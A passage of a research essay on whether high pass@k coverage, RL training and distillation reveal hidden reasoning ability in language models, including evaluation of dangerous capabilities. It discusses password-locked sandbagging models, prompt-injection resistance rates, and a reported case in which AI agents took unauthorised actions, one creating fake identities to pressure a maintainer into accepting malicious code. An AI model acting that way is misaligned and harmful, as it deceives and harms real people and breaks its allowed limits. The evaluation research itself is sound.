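Some researchers argue that RLVR extends coverage only after longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training mainly reinforces solutions that are already likely, which can narrow coverage, and that prolonged training then makes less likely solutions more common.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in a model with one trillion parameters. Coverage with 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while the single-attempt score kept rising. Model size might explain the difference, but neither study shows that it does.

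Longer training may also stop helping if the model makes few attempts per problem. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, with an average math score of about 62%. Increasing the number of attempts to 512 raised the score further. If a problem has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, and 512 attempts have a 40% chance. The reported results are average scores rather than coverage, so they do not show by themselves that the model could solve new problems.

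Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, directly tested whether training lets models solve new problems. They collected high-school competition problems that widely used models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave trained versions of those models 1,024 attempts at each problem. The table includes two versions of Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, a model from the ProRL project. The last column counts only problems that the starting model had failed to solve.

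| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 6 of 115 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 1 | RL | 9 of 115 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, version 2 | Longer RL | 11 of 115 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 21 of 99 |
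| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 66 of 112 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 77 of 116 |

Longer training added only two problems for the 1.5B model. The totals of 6 to 11 may also include some luck. If a starting model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 2,000, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,024 without any training. The 21 problems solved by Skywork-OR1-7B are harder to explain by luck. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its higher training temperature and control of randomness led it to explore more.

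The choice of problems matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a controlled study, RL raised coverage at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This could explain why RLVR adds little coverage on ordinary math benchmarks, which pretraining already covers well.

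*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training procedure that uses repeated sampling to look for this edge. A teacher provides guidance on problems near or beyond the edge, and RL then makes the new methods more reliable. Coverage with 256 attempts rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Because part of the help comes from a teacher, the gain does not show that the models already had the ability.

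Most of the models in these comparisons have 7 billion parameters or more, over 40 times as many as Pythia-160M. The smaller models in the table had learned from a much stronger one before RL began. A model of Pythia's size would produce far fewer correct attempts to learn from, so these results may not apply to it.

Some evidence comes from smaller models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at temperature zero before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts using random sampling, and 23.5% of single attempts were correct. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain that rate, so RL seems to have made the model more reliable at reaching solutions it could already produce. Most of the overall improvement from short training was in formatting, though longer training also brought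 a modest gain in reasoning.

An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did worse. Its pass@k on GSM8K fell quickly during RL and did not recover, according to earlier work by Dang and colleagues that Yue and colleagues cite.

### What a higher single-attempt score consists of

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides the effect of RL on the single-attempt score into three parts. Finishing is the effect of completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability is the effect of getting a larger share of completed answers right. Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the loss from problems where the reverse is true.

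Yang compared 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Given enough tokens to finish, the starting models closed most of this gap without further training, and most of the gain from RL then came from reliability.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and math test sets. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so this measure could easily have overstated RL's benefit. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, by sampling again or reading the solutions, and confirmed only 3.5% of them, about five problems.

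These starting models had all learned to write long chains of thought before RL, so the results may not apply to base models. But the results suggest that a model can score higher after RL without being able to solve new kinds of problems.

### Distillation and the scores of small models

Distillation trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. The small model therefore learns from correct reasoning even on problems it has never solved, so it does not depend on its own rare successes.

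Yue and colleagues found that distillation extends coverage. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model trained further on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage at every number of attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that distilled models solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their base models had failed, while models trained with RL solved 5% to 21%. They caution that the models differ in other ways, so distillation may not account for all of the difference.

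Distillation is a poor test of hidden ability because the correct solutions come from another model. The student must be able to learn the methods in those solutions, but it may have lacked them before training.

Distillation is also the main reason some small models now do so well on MATH. Yang tested five distilled models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, before the RL under study. Three have fewer than 2 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the five models finished 92% to 97% of their attempts at MATH-500, and 85% to 91% of the finished attempts were correct. Multiplying these ranges gives single-attempt scores between about 78% and 88%.

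RL can raise such scores further. *BroRL* lists a score of 91.93%, apparently on MATH, for a model trained with ProRL, the recipe used for the 1.5B Nemotron models.

A model with about ten times as many parameters as Pythia-160M can therefore solve most MATH problems in one attempt, while Pythia-160M covers 57% in 10,000 attempts. But a single attempt now takes much more computation. The limit of 16,000 tokens is about 30 times Pythia-160M's limit of 512. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the five models in Yang's study finished only 56% to 90% of their attempts.

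### Whether models have memorised MATH

MATH has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its test problems and solutions during pretraining. A model could then recall a correct solution in a few of its attempts, and RLVR could make it do so every time. It would look as if RLVR had uncovered hidden reasoning ability.

The evidence for memorisation is indirect. Wen and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-32B's coverage of MATH-500 could be high because the problems are easy for it or because they were in its training data. Without access to the data, they could not tell which. The RLVR model's lead over the base model was largest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data had been collected. This could be because memorisation had helped the base model on older tests, but the problems also differ in other ways.

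Mayilvahanan and colleagues excluded NuminaMath, a large collection of math problems, from their benchmark because Qwen2.5-Math had been pretrained on it. This shows that contamination is a practical concern for these models, but it doesn't show that they had memorised MATH.

Training results can also be misleading when no memorisation is involved. Yang cites studies in which RL with rewards unrelated to correctness produced much of the usual gain, and training on one example produced most of the gain from a full dataset. Such training must mainly have brought out something the model already had, but that could be a reasoning method, a remembered solution or a better habit of formatting answers.

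The five models in Yang's study do much worse on physics than on math, with 21% to 56% of their finished physics answers correct. The gap could be partly due to memorised math problems, training data that focused on mathematics, or the extra difficulty of turning a physical situation into equations.

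## Whether high coverage shows hidden capability

One interpretation of Pythia-160M's 57%, which Yona and colleagues describe in order to dispute it, is that very small models are more capable than researchers had assumed, and that a strong verifier can unlock their "hidden potential". The argument for it has four premises:

1. The model outputs the correct answer to most problems within 10,000 samples.
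2. An output with the correct answer is a solution.
3. A model that sometimes produces a solution has the ability to solve the problem.
4. The verifier reveals that ability and adds nothing.

If all four are true, Pythia-160M can solve most of MATH, and its single-attempt score of 0.27% is misleading.

### Three imaginary solvers

Coverage can rise steeply even for a typist who hits keys at random without seeing the questions. If the keyboard has 50 keys, one of which is Enter and ends the attempt, any given one-digit answer comes up on average once in 50 × 50 = 2,500 attempts, so 10,000 attempts include it 98% of the time. Judging by the training set, about a fifth of MATH problems have one-digit answers. The typist would therefore get about 0.008% of single attempts right but cover about 20% of the problems with 10,000 attempts at each. That is a roughly 2,500-fold rise, compared with about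 210-fold for Pythia-160M.

A person who read out the first 1,000 entries on a list of common answers, without hearing the question, would cover 73% of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues used. Reading the same entries again would cover the same problems, so reproducing a coverage figure is not evidence of ability either.

Finally, imagine a student who works on every problem and solves it by valid steps in one attempt out of a hundred. With 459 attempts at a problem, the student has a 99% chance of writing at least one valid solution.

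If the answer to a problem is 7, all three will almost certainly give it within 10,000 attempts, and someone who checks only the answers can't tell them apart. Probably only the student will find an answer like (1 − √2)/2.

### Whether the model produces the correct answers

The first premise has good evidence, because anyone can recount the 73 covered problems in the released samples. It is less certain that "most" holds for the full test set, where coverage could be slightly below half.

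The choice of 10,000 samples also needs justification. Yue and colleagues, who use coverage to measure the limits of a model's reasoning, concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct chain of reasoning after astronomically many samples, but point out that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers to run.

This is a good reply for long chains of reasoning, which no practical amount of random typing would produce. It works less well for short answers, because 10,000 samples is a practical number but is also ten times the number of guesses on the list. The premise is true of Pythia-160M, but it is equally true of the list reader.

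### When a correct answer is a solution

For some tasks, only the answer matters. Anyone who writes 8,051 as 83 × 97 has factored it, however they found the numbers, because multiplying them confirms the result. A formal proof that a sound checker accepts is also a solution. MATH's scoring program also counts a correct answer as a solution, which is a reasonable convention when a model makes one attempt.

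The convention stops working when a model makes thousands of attempts. Suppose that someone who understands the problem about Tom's marbles answers 7 in 90% of attempts, and someone who is guessing answers 7 in 1.5% of attempts. In a single attempt, the person who understands is 60 times as likely to answer 7. In 10,000 attempts, both are almost certain to answer 7 at least once, so getting at least one 7 is no evidence of understanding.

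In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a simpler example of a correct answer that is not a solution. A user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot's answer of 57 is correct, but it does not show that the chatbot can add.

How often a correct answer comes from valid reasoning depends on the model. Yue and colleagues tested much larger base models and found validly reasoned solutions to most of the problems those models rarely solved. Yona and colleagues, however, found errors in nearly all the Pythia-12B solutions they read that had reached the correct answer. The Pythia models solved no problems on CodeContests, where a short guess can't pass the tests.

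### Whether occasional success is an ability

A few months before Brown and colleagues published their results, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) explicitly inferred ability from occasional success in their paper *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They trained LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on about 7,500 questions for each benchmark, then sampled 256 answers to each test question.

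| Benchmark | One attempt | At least one correct answer in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 97.7% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 7.9% | 72.0% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability and that its main problem was "instability", meaning it could produce correct answers but not consistently. They also pointed out that 72.0% is higher than GPT-4's reported 42.5% on MATH, although only the smaller model's score relied on an oracle verifier.

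To make the model more consistent, they trained it on up to 480,000 MATH-style questions with solutions, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Its single-attempt score on MATH rose to 40.6%. Coverage with 256 attempts changed little as they added training data. They took this as evidence that training had improved consistency rather than underlying ability.

The case for hidden capability is convincing for GSM8K, because no fixed guess would be right half the time. It is weaker for MATH. The model's single-attempt score of 7.9% is about three times what a program would get by always answering 2, so the model probably makes some use of the questions. But 100 guesses from the list of common answers cover about half of Brown and colleagues' problems, so much of the 72.0% coverage could be luck.

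The flat coverage also does not settle whether the model learned new methods in training. A problem that the model used to get right by luck and now solves properly counts as covered both before and after training. The 480,000 solutions from a much stronger model could well have taught it some new methods.

The best defence of the third premise is that small errors add up. Li and colleagues assume that if a model gets each step right with probability a, it gets a solution with s steps right with probability

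a^s

On GSM8K, they estimate that more training data raised a, the chance of getting each step right, from 78.9% to 94.2%. For a five-step problem, that would raise the success rate from 31% to 74%. Similarly, the student who succeeds once in a hundred attempts at a ten-step problem could be getting each step right 63% of the time. Such a student may know a good deal of mathematics despite scoring 1%.

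However, a low success rate can also come from choosing steps at random. If each of the ten steps offers two plausible moves and only one is right, a student who tosses a coin at each step will succeed, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. Every step in the successful attempt will be valid, although the student had no reason for choosing any of them.

### Reliable success at the task itself

Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of ability that excludes such luck. They say a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions (including the prompt and sampling settings), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is "directed at" the task. An output is directed at a task if that best explains the output, which does not require the model to have intentions.

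They suggest testing whether the model's answer changes when the problem itself changes but stays the same when only the wording does. In the marble problem, giving Tom a second red marble raises the correct answer from 7 to 8, while calling the marbles balls leaves it at 7. Since a model's samples vary anyway, an evaluator would have to compare how often the model gives each answer before and after the change. The typist and the list reader would give 7 and 8 as often as before.

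Harding and Sharadin measure ability by discarding outputs that are not directed at the task and calculating the success rate among the rest. A model with a single-attempt score of 1% may therefore have the ability, if it writes something irrelevant in 99 attempts and a correct solution in the one attempt that addresses the problem. The imaginary student also succeeds once in 100 attempts but works on the problem every time, so the student does not have the ability.

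The third premise could therefore be true of Pythia-160M if nearly all its wrong outputs were irrelevant text. On the problems it solved at least once, about 0.5% of its attempts had the correct answer, so more than 99% would have to be irrelevant. The evaluator would also need to identify the relevant attempts without checking whether their answers were correct, since otherwise every model would pass. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in claiming that a model has an ability when it addresses the task on only a narrow range of questions.

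Harding and Sharadin also describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random and is in effect the typist. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any text that a real language model writes, but they argue that very few claims about its abilities are true.

Yue and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts a problem as within a model's potential if any of its k samples is correct. They say they are not measuring practical usefulness. Their definition is easier to defend for comparing a model before and after training than for describing what one model can do, because in the comparison both versions have the same number of chances to get a correct answer by luck.

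### What the verifier contributes

The fourth premise has some intuitive appeal, because the verifier writes none of the text. But choosing one sample out of many also supplies information, and one can calculate how much. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits:

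log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0

A verifier that picks one of 10,000 samples can supply up to about 13 bits of information. Naming one of 1,000 possible answers takes at most about 10 bits on average, and a common answer takes fewer. The answer 2, correct for 2.69% of the training problems, takes log₂(1/0.0269), or about 5.2 bits.

The verifier's answer key can thus supply all the information about which answer to a MATH problem is correct. It does so for the list reader, which gives the same 1,000 answers to every question.

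The verifier supplies more information when the solver succeeds less often. If a fraction p of the samples is correct, keeping only those adds log₂(1/p) bits.

| Solver | Success rate | Bits from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average on MATH | 26% | 1.9 |
| The imaginary student | 1% | 6.6 |
| Pythia-160M, average on the problems it solved | 0.48% | 7.7 |
| A person who picks from 1,000 answers at random | 0.1% | 10.0 |
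| Any solver with one success in 10,000 | 0.01% | 13.3 |

At Pythia-160M's average success rate, the verifier supplies 7.7 bits, enough to pick one of about 200 equally likely answers. For many MATH problems, that is most or all of the information in the answer.

A verifier supplies only a small share of the information needed for a long proof. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, picking one specific sequence of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits, and the verifier's 13 bits are less than 1% of that. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because many different sequences may be valid proofs, but the model still has to supply the grammar of the formal language, the names of the theorems it uses and most of the steps.

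Finding a short proof by repeated sampling is weaker evidence of capability than finding a long one. Suppose that a model can write grammatical Lean but picks each tactic at random from 20 plausible ones. There are then 20³ = 8,000 possible three-tactic proofs, so a checker could find the right one among 10,000 samples without much help from the model. There are about 10 trillion possible ten-tactic proofs. A model that finds a valid one within 10,000 attempts must be choosing its tactics far better than at random, unless a great many of them are valid.

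Another defence of the fourth premise applies when the verifier is a program that anyone can run. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if evaluators use the same software in all their tests, it makes sense to treat that software as part of the model. On this view, a language model that always comes with Lean can have the ability to prove theorems, even if Lean supplies some of the information. The combination would work just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved.

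An answer key cannot help with a problem that nobody has solved. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. For translation, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, using an answer key to check 10,000 attempts at each problem is much more like including the dictionary.

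### Success after a little training

A verifier has to supply new information for every problem, whereas training supplies information once and the model can then use it on problems it has never seen. This suggests another definition of ability, under which a model can already do a task if a small amount of training makes it succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin count the trained model as a different model, but they accept its success after so little training as indirect evidence about the original.

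Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well training brings out abilities they had hidden in a model. For MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve problems at its normal level when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the model's performance without using the password.

Training on a few good solutions written by GPT-4 was enough to restore most of the lost performance. One example was often enough for tasks that require long answers, such as math and programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one group of problems also restored performance on others. When only poor examples were available, reinforcement learning could still restore most of the performance, unless the examples were too poor.

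The locked model imitated a model that was weak at mathematics, a trained version of Pythia-1B, which has about six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test whether a few examples would improve the Pythia model itself, which is the experiment that would be relevant to Pythia-160M's 57% coverage.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to bring out hidden abilities in other models. According to a summary of the paper, training worked best, putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, and directly altering the model's internal activity did not. Training on correct examples is now the most common method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

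These experiments show that a little training can recover an ability that is already there. The reverse inference, that an ability must have been there if training produces it, depends on how much the training taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Before each training example, they record how many bits the current model needs to encode the correct output, which is log₂(1/p) if the model gives that output probability p. They add up these costs and subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

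EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses on five examples are 6, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits, and L_test is 2 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is then 15 − 10 = 5 bits, which is roughly how much the model learned that also applies to new examples. If the outputs are random, the model has nothing general to learn and the EDL is close to zero.

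*Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. It measures this on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures the size of the change to the model. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

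Li and colleagues trained their model on 480,000 solutions, far more than this kind of light training uses, so the 40.6% it reached is weak evidence of what it could do beforehand. Donoway and colleagues also point out that a model improves quickly at first by learning the right format, which is distinct from gaining an ability. A test on Pythia-160M would have to separate these two effects.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

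Evaluators who test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon have more reason to worry about missing an ability than about overstating one. Harding and Sharadin accept that how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

Coverage is the right measure when an attacker can try again cheaply, recognise success and lose little by failing. Hacking often meets these conditions, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has given them control of a system. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average, which could be a small price for access to a company's network.

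Many attempts also help test what a model can do when it usually refuses. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to be harmless mostly makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, without removing the ability to do them. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 and gives a working answer once would almost always look safe in a single-attempt test.

Coverage is misleading if the answers are easy to guess, as they are on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. It is also misleading if the user can't recognise a correct answer. One correct set of laboratory instructions among thousands of plausible but wrong ones has limited use for someone who would need weeks to test each one.

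Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to the attacker's discovery with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. With unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before being discovered is

p / (p + d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, the chance is one in six, while coverage would approach 100%.

### What recent evaluation reports measure

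Recent reports often give both a model's average success rate and some measure of what it achieves with several attempts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can figure out how a program works without its source code.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

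If GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to succeed on every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its score rose much less, which shows that its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed 12% of single attempts but almost never failed all four attempts at a task, so its single-attempt score understates what a persistent attacker could do with it.

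The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports average success over five or ten runs on its hacking tasks, with a limit on the number of tokens per run. For "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it plots the average number of steps completed over ten runs and marks some models' best attempts. The best attempt matters because an average of 16 steps could mean that a model completes 16 steps in every run, or that it completes all 32 in half its runs and none in the rest.

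Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If a model fails all ten attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence requires about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

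Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses real software in its FrontierCyber benchmark. It reports each model's success rate with the supporting software that works best for that model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* stresses that success rates were low but that each success meant breaking into a current, commonly used system. It also compares the average cost per success with the previous model's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges but found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Guessing is not a plausible explanation for such successes, and an attacker may need only one.

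Evaluators have to reverse the measure when they test safeguards, because one failure can be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores the model against simulated attackers who adapt their requests to its replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts.

This makes small differences in reliability important. In another test, OpenAI found that the rate at which the model resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it reads had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 100 attacks would succeed 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one.

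Repeated runs can also reveal rare behaviour that nobody asked for. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. At the overall rate of 8%, a test with five runs would miss this behaviour about 65% of the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, so the rate differed between models.
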